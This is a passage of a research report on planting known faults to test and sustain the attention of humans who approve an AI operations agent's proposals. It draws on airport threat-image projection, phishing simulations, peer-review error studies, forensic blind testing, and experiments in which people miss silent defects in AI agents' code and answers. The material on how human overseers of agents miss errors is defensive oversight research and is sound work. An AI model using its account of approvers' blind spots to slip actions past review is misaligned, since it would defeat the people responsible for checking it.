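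Becker and colleagues repeated the burst experiment and added a version much closer to seeding. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with 12 items in each trial. Each student did one block of 250 trials without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they did 250 trials of the same kind plus 50 extra trials with feedback. About half of the students got the extra trials in a single burst in the middle of the block, and half of those trials contained a T. The others got extra trials scattered at random through the block, which the researchers call *probes*, and all 50 contained a T.

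Students found more of the real targets in the blocks with extra trials, and scattering those trials worked at least as well as presenting them in a burst. Becker and colleagues scored only the ordinary trials, so success on the extra ones doesn't inflate the result. This is the best evidence that planted items can improve the detection of real ones. However, the study planted targets much more often than airports do. The extra trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, and two thirds of all targets were planted, whereas airports project threats into 1% to 4% of bags.

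The two research groups disagree about what improved. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition and did not rise measurably. Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity went up and the criterion did not change, but I think a rise in false alarms would have been easy to miss.

If a shift in criterion alone had raised detection from 60% to 70%, false alarms would have risen only from about 1.1% to 2.2%.

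A later experiment in the same paper further supports their view. Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes and found that probes didn't change the criterion or the number of items students inspected, but did draw their eyes towards items that looked like the frequently planted target. If this is right, the students improved because they looked in better places.

Another of their experiments shows a drawback of that mechanism. Students searched for two rare targets, a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each one appeared in the probes. Students improved most on the target that appeared most often, which suggests that the benefit barely extends to targets that aren't planted. If the faults planted in an approval queue are mainly restarts of the wrong application, approvers might get better at catching wrong restarts but little better at catching a bad change to a security setting.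 Reading a diagnosis is a different task from finding a letter, so the result may not carry over to approvers, but it is a reason to vary the planted faults.

A result from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. Double screening is a demanding standard, so catch trials could fall short of it and still improve on a single reader working without them.

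### Does the benefit need feedback?

Becker and colleagues also tested whether feedback explains the benefit of probes, and concluded that feedback alone does not. Probes helped because they made targets seem more common, at least when the planted items made up a sixth of the work.

Feedback can make matters worse, depending on what it confirms. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which rare targets led to a stricter criterion only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. In one, people watched for road hazards, and in another, novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that people were right to see no target, so they learn not to expect one.

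An operations agent gives similar feedback. After the 3:47 a.m. approval, it reports that memory is down to 42% and marks the incident as resolved. An approver who reads hundreds of such messages repeatedly sees evidence that approving is the right answer. If approvals work like these search tasks, telling approvers when they have missed a planted fault would counteract that effect.

Overstating misses can make reviewers too suspicious. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, researchers gave people exaggerated feedback about their misses, and they became too ready to report cancer. If an organisation dramatises every planted fault its approvers miss, they could start rejecting sound fixes during an outage.

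### What the FAA planned to measure, and what auditors found

The FAA designed its evaluation of TIP on the CTX 5000 to test how TIP affects working screeners. The CTX 5000 scans checked bags and raises an alarm when it detects a possible explosive. A screener then studies the images and either clears the bag or declares it suspect. This resembles an approval queue, since a person decides whether to accept a machine's judgement.

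Cormier and Fobes planned to enrol 10 to 15 newly trained screeners in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. After at least eight hours of work without TIP, each screener would take a test away from the baggage line, with 15 alarms caused by bombs and 15 false ones. Screeners would then work with TIP for about two weeks, at roughly five projections a day, and take a second test with new images. In the next phase, the rate would drop to two a day for two months, to see whether performance held up.

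The document is a plan and contains no results, but its design could not have shown whether TIP makes screeners more alert or only measures their alertness, because it had no comparison group working without TIP. New screeners would probably have improved over two weeks anyway, and Cormier and Fobes concede that they might not be able to separate learning from motivation. Half of the alarms in each test were bombs, so the test itself would have made screeners expect them. The minimum standard was also low, since TIP would meet it if screeners did about as well on the second test as on the first.

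By 1999 TIP was running on a later model, the CTX 5500, and screeners were interfering with it. Stefani (1999), an official in the US Department of Transportation's inspector general's office, reports in *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* that operators at two airports had learned passwords meant for supervisors. At one of these airports, they had sometimes switched TIP off and at other times changed the rate from one projection in 50 bags to one in three, with no random variation, so anyone who knew the settings could predict when the next fake bomb would appear.

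Elsewhere, nobody had told the airlines what projection rate to use, and auditors found one busy machine set to show one projection about every eight bags. Stefani advised the FAA not to rely on any TIP data until proper controls had been working for some time, and the FAA agreed. Comparing airports with high and low projection rates would have meant very little, because the rates reflected local habits and some screeners were choosing their own.

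Two other FAA exercises concerned measurement, not alertness. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) describes a small study in Reno that compared how well the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst detected real test objects. All ten worked with TIP, so the study could not show how TIP affected their attention. Investigators also criticised the study because the screening company had collected the TIP scores well before the tests with real objects. An FAA evaluation in 2000 supported using TIP as an additional way to measure screeners.

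It has nonetheless become common to claim that TIP keeps people alert. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Zurich organisation that sells software for analysing TIP data, calls TIP very valuable for motivation and attention because screeners see more threats and get immediate feedback. This reasoning fits the laboratory results, but the newsletter includes no comparison with screeners who worked without TIP.

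### What a catch rate describes when reviewers expect seeds

Suppose an organisation tests one team with planted faults for a month, records a catch rate of 80% and then stops planting them. Because of reactivity, it does not know whether the team still catches 80% of faults.

In a study with Oslo Airport described in CASRA's newsletter, screeners worked through a simulated baggage task for an hour, and their detection rate stayed steady whether or not they took breaks. An earlier study of TIP data from working checkpoints had found that detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. CASRA suggests that the Oslo screeners may have tried harder because they knew they were being tested, though it also notes that they worked in a quieter setting and came from a different airport.

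Measuring the size of this effect requires comparing how often reviewers catch the agent's real mistakes with and without seeds, because a queue without seeds has no seed catch rate. The made-up figures below show three different situations with identical seed results.

| Situation | Seeds caught | Real faults caught with seeding | Real faults caught without seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds measure attention and leave it unchanged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
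| Seeds raise attention | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Seeds are easier to catch than real faults | 80% | 50% | 50% |

An organisation could test this by randomly assigning teams different rates of planted faults, such as none, one proposal in 500 and one in 50. Independent experts would re-examine a random sample of each team's real decisions without knowing which team had made them. They would need to check rejections as well as approvals, because the share of real faults a team caught depends on both. Comparing that share across teams would show whether planting faults makes reviewers more alert. Comparing it with the share of planted faults the same team caught would show whether planted faults measure alertness accurately.

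Random assignment matters because organisations tend to plant more faults where they are already worried. If the most careless teams got the most planted faults, planting them would appear to make people careless. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, since colleagues who share an on-call rota will talk about the planted faults they have seen.

Switching seeds on and off within a single team would take fewer resources but be harder to interpret. In the burst experiments, the change in criterion outlasted the burst, so a team's first weeks without seeds might still show the effect of the seeded weeks before. Those experiments don't show how long the effect would last in a job.

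All teams should hear the same announcement that tests may occur, including those that will receive no planted faults. Any difference between the seeded and unseeded teams then comes from the planted faults and the reveals. With enough teams, an organisation could withhold the announcement from some unseeded teams to measure the effect of expecting a test, or delay the reveals in some seeded teams to measure the effect of feedback. It could also give some teams only one kind of planted fault and check whether they get better at catching other kinds.

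The re-examination takes the most work. If 1% of proposals are faulty and approvers miss half of those, experts would have to re-examine about 2,000 approvals to find ten missed faults. Because faults would be rare in their sample too, the experts would be prone to the same misses as the approvers. Mixing some known faults into the experts' sample would show how many they overlook.

An organisation that can't do this could at least analyse each approver's first seed separately. Approvers who have never had a reveal have had less reason to change their behaviour, so the catch rate on first seeds, pooled across many approvers, should reflect normal attention better than the rate on later ones. Anthropic's experiment had this advantage because it swapped only one command per tester, although the testers knew they were taking part in paid testing. If the catch rate climbs steeply after the first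 reveal, approvers have become more alert, have learned to recognise seeds, or both, and only their record on real faults can show which.

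## What have simulated phishing campaigns shown about testing people with fakes?

Phishing emails trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, and many employers test their staff by sending them fake ones. Research on these tests is stronger than the airport research in that several large trials randomly assigned employees to receive training or no training. Training made little difference to how people handled later fakes, but results varied greatly depending on which fake was sent.

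### How a campaign runs

A security team, often working from a vendor's templates, prepares a harmless email that imitates a fraudulent one. It might say that the recipient's account has a problem and give a link to fix it. The team sets the company's email filter to let the message through, then sends it without warning. Software records who clicks the link. Anyone who does usually sees a page explaining that the email was a test and listing the signs they missed, which is called *embedded training*. Many companies also add a button to the email program for reporting suspicious messages, and log who uses it.

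The fake email in a phishing simulation corresponds to a planted faulty proposal, and clicking on it corresponds to approving the proposal. The training page then reveals the test and gives a lesson. Most phishing campaigns show this page only to people who fail, whereas airport screeners get feedback on the planted threats they catch as well as the ones they miss.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

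*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at a large American medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent each of more than 19,500 employees one fake email a month, using ten different emails in all.

The centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw training if they clicked. The training gave either general advice or advice about the particular email, as either a page to read or a series of questions. The fifth group, the control, saw only a "page not found" error. The order of the emails also varied at random, so a particularly convincing email did not reach everyone in the same month.

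On average, the training groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and it varied between emails. When an email warned that hackers had stolen the recipient's password, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1% of the training groups. When an email announced a new vacation policy, 31% of the control group clicked, as did 30% to 32% of each training group.

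The 1.7-point average covers everyone assigned to training, including people who had never seen a training page because they had not yet clicked on anything. The effect may have been larger on people who did see one, but an employer that runs such a programme gets the average effect.

Staff also had to take a yearly online security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. People who had finished the course in the past month did about as badly as people who had not taken it for over a year. Because the course was compulsory, the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it shows only that recent training was no better than older training.

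The training pages did so little partly because people barely looked at them. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of visits lasted zero seconds, although script-blocking software may account for some of those. More than three quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and only 24% ended with the person clicking the button to confirm they had finished. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people had grown tired of the training, since people finished repeat sessions about as often as first ones.

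People who finished an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who left one early. Answering the questions may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a training page without questions did no better than people who left it early. But finishing that page took only a click at the bottom, while finishing the interactive session meant answering every question, so the people who finished the session may still have been more careful to begin with.

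### The choice of email mattered more than the training

The table shows how many recipients clicked on each email.

| What the email claimed | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Your Outlook account is suspended | 1.8% |
| Hackers have stolen your password | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits is about to open | 7.6% |
| A colleague has shared a document | 9.0% |
| A doctor has shared a file for urgent review | 9.2% |
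| A document is waiting for you on DocuSign | 9.6% |
| You must sign the new building evacuation plan | 10.3% |
| You have a speeding fine | 18.6% |
| A new dress code is coming into force | 27.7% |
| The vacation and sick leave policy has changed | 30.8% |

Failure rates for the least and most successful emails differed by 29 percentage points, about 17 times the average effect of training. A security team that sent the vacation notice in January and the Outlook notice in August could report that failures had fallen from 31% to 2%, even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why some earlier studies without a control group found falling failure rates.

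In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a conference talk about the trial, Dameff and Mirian (2025) said, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" They also urged employers to stop punishing staff who fail.

A single test is a poor guide to which staff are vulnerable. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked on a simulated phishing email, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven fakes and then clicked on the eighth.

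Some people were more susceptible than others, though. Among those who received all eight of the most widely sent emails, 56% clicked at least once and 9.8% clicked at least three times. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, those figures would have been about 66% and 6%. But an employer could not safely assume that someone with three clicks was unusually susceptible, because many people would reach three by bad luck.

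Catch rates in an approval queue would have the same problem. Suppose that all the faulty proposals planted in March are to restart the wrong application, while those planted in April are to restart the right one, but based on the previous day's memory graph. The catch rate could drop steeply even if approvers were reading as carefully as before.

### Rating how hard a fake is to spot

One remedy is to rate how hard each fake is to spot and interpret the results accordingly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) has published a guide to one such method, the Phish Scale, which organisations around the world have adopted. Slides from NIST illustrate the problem with click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%.

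The rater first counts the *cues* in the email, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious web address, and then judges its *premise alignment*, meaning how well the story fits the recipient's work. An email with few cues and high premise alignment is the hardest to detect. The grid below, from *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), shows how the two ratings combine.

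| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Rozema and Davis tested the Phish Scale and the value of training at an American financial technology firm. They randomly assigned employees to video lectures, lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training, then sent each person one fake email. Among the 12,511 people who completed the study, the click rate was 7.0% for emails the scale rated easy, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. Rozema and Davis describe this as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale.

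However, the difficulty labels don't match the published scores. A notice about an undelivered email, a warning about a restricted phone and an invitation to a performance review each had 16 cues and the highest alignment score. All three should be medium according to the grid, but the first was labeled easy, the second medium and the third hard. Another email was labeled hard although it had weak alignment and 18 cues, the most in the study, and should be easy according to the grid.

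The click rates are therefore weak evidence for the scale. They suggest that the firm's security staff could tell easy emails from hard ones, assuming the staff finalized the labels before sending the emails.

Premise alignment is also hard to judge. At UC San Diego Health, two of the emails posed as human resources notices about staff benefits, one on benefits enrolment and the other on vacation policy. The vacation policy email had four times the failure rate of the enrolment email.

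Training made no measurable difference at the financial firm, where 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of untrained staff clicked. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), an earlier poster from the same project, said that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full paper, 9.9% of people with interactive training and 8.9% of untrained people reported the email, a difference that was not statistically significant.

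The trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health, because the untrained group had only 462 people. The firm needed most employees to complete the training for compliance reasons.

### Warnings before the click and reports after it

In another large trial, training seemed to make people slightly worse at spotting fakes. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight fakes. Half were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one, for instance by entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), while the other half clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%).

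Reading the page was voluntary, and Lain and colleagues don't claim that compulsory training would have the same effect. They suggest the page may have given people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

A warning at the top of the email worked much better. People whose fakes carried a short warning clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in a similar-sized group without warnings. A more detailed warning was not significantly better than a short one. But the company put these warnings only on its fakes, not on real emails that its filter rated as suspicious. Some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test, so the effect on real phishing could be smaller.

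Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested whether a message sent before a fake phishing email affected how many people clicked. They invited about 830 staff at a large Norwegian hospital to fill in a questionnaire. Half, chosen at random, received a version with a message designed to make them uncomfortable about any conflict between their security beliefs and their behaviour. Among people who answered and then received the fake email, 44% of those who had seen the message clicked, compared with 65% of those who had not. Among the 753 people who didn't answer, 53% clicked.

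The differences were not statistically significant. The randomised comparison included only 66 people, so the results are compatible with no benefit or with a reduction of more than 40 percentage points. The trial tested a reminder before the email, so it is not evidence for or against the findings on training after a click. Its one fake email fooled more than half of the staff, far more than even the vacation notice did at UC San Diego Health. The difference between the emails probably explains part of that gap, but the staff and the hospitals differed too.

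Lain and colleagues had more encouraging results on reporting. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. On average, 68% of a person's reports were correct, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam are counted as correct. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department examined only about 1.5 emails a day. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months.

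In the last five months, the reports also led the researchers to 252 large, real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, so they could have missed a benefit of the training at UC San Diego Health.

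### The case for continuing the simulations

Defenders of simulations argue that the training was at fault. Phished agrees in *Traditional phishing training doesn't work* that the usual simulations and training pages have no impact, and it recommends a broader programme. Phished sells training, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Some independent evidence suggests that the content of training matters. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which some people learned mindfulness techniques and others received more rules about phishing. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely to fall for a fake phishing email than either the group given rules or an untrained group.

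Other results suggest that people benefit mainly from being reminded. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by Lain and others, found that training pages slightly reduced later failures. Emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well.

A better defence of simulations is still possible, because regular testing might have made the whole workforce warier. The two longest trials, at UC San Diego Health and in Lain and colleagues' company, would not have detected this. They measured the value of the training by comparing trained with untrained staff, and everyone received the same fakes. For an approval queue, the experiment with unseeded teams described earlier would help show whether the tests themselves keep people alert.

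*Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, from UC San Diego, reports that the researchers would rather organisations invested in technical protection. They recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website, which can protect people even after they click. For an operations agent, the equivalent would be a control that stops a harmful action even if the approver misses it, such as a rule that the agent can't restart an application whose memory use is normal.

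### How approving proposals differs from reading email

The poor results for phishing training may not apply to approvers. A nurse who clicks on a fake vacation notice is in the middle of other work, and the training page is one more interruption. Ho and colleagues think this is probably why so few people read it. Reviewing proposals is part of an approver's job, so an engineer who has just approved restarting the wrong application has a reason to find out what went wrong, and may spend more than ten seconds on the explanation. An engineer who is also writing code, or who has just been woken at night, is in a position closer to the nurse's.

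A phishing test is also easier to pass without paying attention, because someone who never opens the email passes if the employer counts only clicks. The share of staff who don't click is therefore a poor stand-in for a catch rate. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 10.4% of people clicked and 9.6% reported the email, so at least 80% did neither. Some of them must have recognised the fake and ignored it, while others may never have seen it. A seed in an approval queue usually produces a clear catch or miss, because the agent can't act until someone decides on its proposal.

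The signs of a fake also differ between phishing emails and agent proposals. Many of the cues in the Phish Scale are flaws in presentation, such as spelling mistakes, and Rozema and Davis point out that AI-written phishing can lack them. An operations agent's bad proposals are likely to be as well written as its good ones, so a difficulty scale for seeds would have to rate how obvious the mismatch is between the evidence and the proposed action.

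Attackers often send the same email to many people, so one person's report can also protect the others. At Rozema and Davis's firm, 17 fake emails drew both clicks and reports, and someone reported 9 of them before anyone clicked. But an agent's proposal may go to only one approver, and the agent can act as soon as that person accepts it. The team then depends on whoever is on call to catch a mistake, because colleagues who would have spotted it have no chance to report it first.

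## What happens when errors are planted in work that experts review, including the work of AI agents?

An engineer who reviews a proposal to restart prod-api has to follow an argument, and its conclusion can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. Experiments in which people judge a flawed scientific paper or faulty computer code are therefore closer to proposal approval than tests in which baggage screeners look for weapons in images. Reviewers in the paper and code experiments missed a large share of the errors, even when they were qualified and knew they were taking part in a study.

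### Flawed papers sent to peer reviewers

Before a medical journal publishes a paper, it asks outside experts, called peer reviewers, whether the paper is sound. Like an approver, a peer reviewer sees a conclusion with the evidence and reasoning behind it, and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes an experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that nobody spotted more than five and that 16% spotted none.

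The experiment also bears on reactivity, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being studied. One group of reviewers did not know they were part of a study, like the Linux maintainers to whom researchers later sent faulty patches. Another group knew but was otherwise treated the same. Godlee found no statistically significant differences between groups, and reports that reviewers in these two groups identified an average of 1.9 weaknesses. However, only about 44 people per group replied, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

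A larger trial at the same journal tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper.

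| Average number of major errors found | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught reviewers | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop reviewers | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Untrained reviewers | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Trained reviewers found more errors than untrained ones in the second paper, which they received two to three months after the training. On the third, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier scores. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit did not last. But the trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because untrained reviewers improved more. Reviewers may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find. Some of the weaker reviewers had also dropped out.

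Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of research up to April 2022, found only one trial that measured error detection, and rated that trial's evidence as low-certainty.

### Finding the errors or reaching the right verdict

The reviewers did better in their recommendations than in finding errors. Schroter and colleagues considered all three papers bad enough to reject. Of the reviewers who completed at least one more review, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, although they had found fewer than a third of its major errors on average. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

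An approver can reject a planted proposal after noticing only one of its faults. If the proposal names the wrong application, uses an old memory graph and misreads the deployment history, a rejection would not show whether the approver had noticed all three. The result is easier to interpret when the planted proposal has a single fault.

But a correct verdict isn't always evidence of good judgement. On the second paper, 92% of self-taught reviewers and 84% of workshop reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Every test paper was flawed, so the trial couldn't measure how often reviewers rejected sound papers. Training may have made people better at telling good papers from bad, harsher towards all papers, or both.

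Detection also depended on the type of error. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair method of deciding which participants get which treatment. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. These may be harder to catch because the reviewer has to know something the paper leaves out. An operations agent could make a similar mistake by proposing a restart that suits prod-api but interrupts another team's database repair.

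Using published papers also meant that some reviewers found the originals when they searched for related work. Some then assumed that the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors. Approvers could similarly recognise a seed based on an old incident if they can search the incident history.

### Mock cases at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has mixed fake cases into its ordinary workload since 2015. Its analysts mostly work out answers themselves, such as how much alcohol a blood sample contains, rather than judge someone else's, so the programme is weak evidence of how often approvers catch bad proposals. It does provide good evidence of what it takes to disguise tests as real work.

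Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a quality division, separate from the analysts, prepares the laboratory's test cases. For a drink-driving case, staff buy vials of blood with a known alcohol level, remove the supplier's labels and put the vials into a standard police kit. They take the suspect's name from a website that generates names, a Houston address from an online map and a case number from the police records system.

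Several police officers let the quality staff submit requests in their names. The staff tell the officer about each request, so that the officer will recognize the case if an analyst calls with a question. For drug tests, the police supply real drugs that they were about to destroy. By 2018 the laboratory aimed to submit mock cases equal to about 5% of each section's usual output.

Analysts had completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018. In 40 of these, a second firearms examiner knowingly took part in a check of a colleague's work. The table covers the other 861.

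| Type of work | Mock cases completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs in the body | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **861** | **51 (6%)** |

Small details revealed that the cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so quality staff began to write messily or with the wrong hand. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their drug samples produced almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. Another item's evidence record listed the quality division among those who had handled it.

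The true recognition rate may differ from 6% because analysts may not have reported every suspicion, and some of their correct guesses may have been luck. One examiner identified a mock case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before.

Recognising a test item would undermine the test more in an approval queue than in a blood-alcohol laboratory. An approver who realises that a proposal was planted knows to reject it without finding the fault, whereas an analyst who realises that a blood sample is a test still has to measure the alcohol.

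### What the mock cases revealed

The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. Unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the test. In one case, quality staff had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst reported both drugs. The people planting faults in an approval queue could likewise make a mistake in preparing a proposal and penalise an approver who was right.

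Some lapses did not affect the score. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the drug analysis then made that work impossible. The case still counted as satisfactory, apparently because the laboratory scored drug cases only on whether the analyst named the expected substance. The laboratory then added a third check for the box. In another case, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages on a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions.

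A perfect record can also depend on whether inconclusive answers count as errors. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, analysed 558 comparisons in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never wrongly declared a match or wrongly ruled one out, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of all comparisons and in 74% of those where the items came from different guns.

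The laboratory does not count "inconclusive" as an error, and it had deliberately included difficult evidence. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have no recorded errors. The equivalent in an approval queue is an approver who escalates every awkward proposal. Escalating prevents the damage, but someone else then has to find the fault, so an organisation should report escalations separately from rejections.

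There is some evidence that analysts do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both declared and disguised tests. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, including missed and false findings. This differs from Godlee's result with peer reviewers, and it suggests that a scheduled exercise could make approvers look more careful than they normally are.

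### How the laboratory's staff took to the tests

Analysts who correctly spot a mock case receive a coffee-shop gift card and have to explain what gave the test away, which helps the quality staff improve the next one. Those who wrongly call a real case fake pay a dollar. Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An approver who is this aware of being tested could spend time looking for signs of a test instead of reading the evidence.

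Neuman and colleagues add that the results help examiners defend their work in court. This gives examiners their own reason to want the programme, which engineers approving restarts would mostly lack. The laboratory had a reason too, because it grew out of what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls "a notorious public failure of justice".

The evidence on acceptance is limited, however. It comes from the laboratory's own staff, who describe engagement and management support but report no survey of the analysts. Analysts also passed every test in the published results, and people may feel differently about a programme once it has caught them making a serious mistake.

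Mock cases take staff time and money to produce. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to maintain such a programme, and Houston spent nearly $29,000 on blood samples in 2018.

### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

The experiment closest to proposal approval is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *visible failure*, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

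They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The table shows how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
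| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds on a customer's bill instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

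An attentive engineer could make the same kind of mistake by opening the memory graph, seeing that it looks alarming and approving the restart without checking which application the graph belongs to.

An approver only has to reject a bad proposal, not repair it. By that standard, participants succeeded in 32 attempts (45%), including four in which they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people found fault with correct code.

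As with phishing emails, the results depended heavily on the choice of test. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts. They fixed another defect, in which the code merged back-to-back classes, in only 1 of 12.

### Confidence, feedback and visible failures

Participants often couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative, because they tended to rate themselves higher than usual on tasks where they found the defect.

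Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably showed whether someone would catch a defect. Until better measures exist, an organisation can't easily replace planted faults with sensors that monitor how attentive its approvers seem.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their code had worked. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. The share of attempts that included extra checking stayed at about 92%, but the checks were better targeted. This is encouraging for the practice of telling approvers about planted faults afterwards, but every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. Suspicion probably contributed too, since one participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

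Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, a planted fault might make an approver more careful with the next proposal but have little effect on the one after that.

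### Real mistakes by a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that looks up information and carries out tasks on websites. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The researchers planted no errors because the agent made enough of its own.

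In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised that process most. A well-written diagnosis could mislead an approver in the same way.

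For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements, with links to the agent's evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the rest. The first two rows of the table below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
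| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

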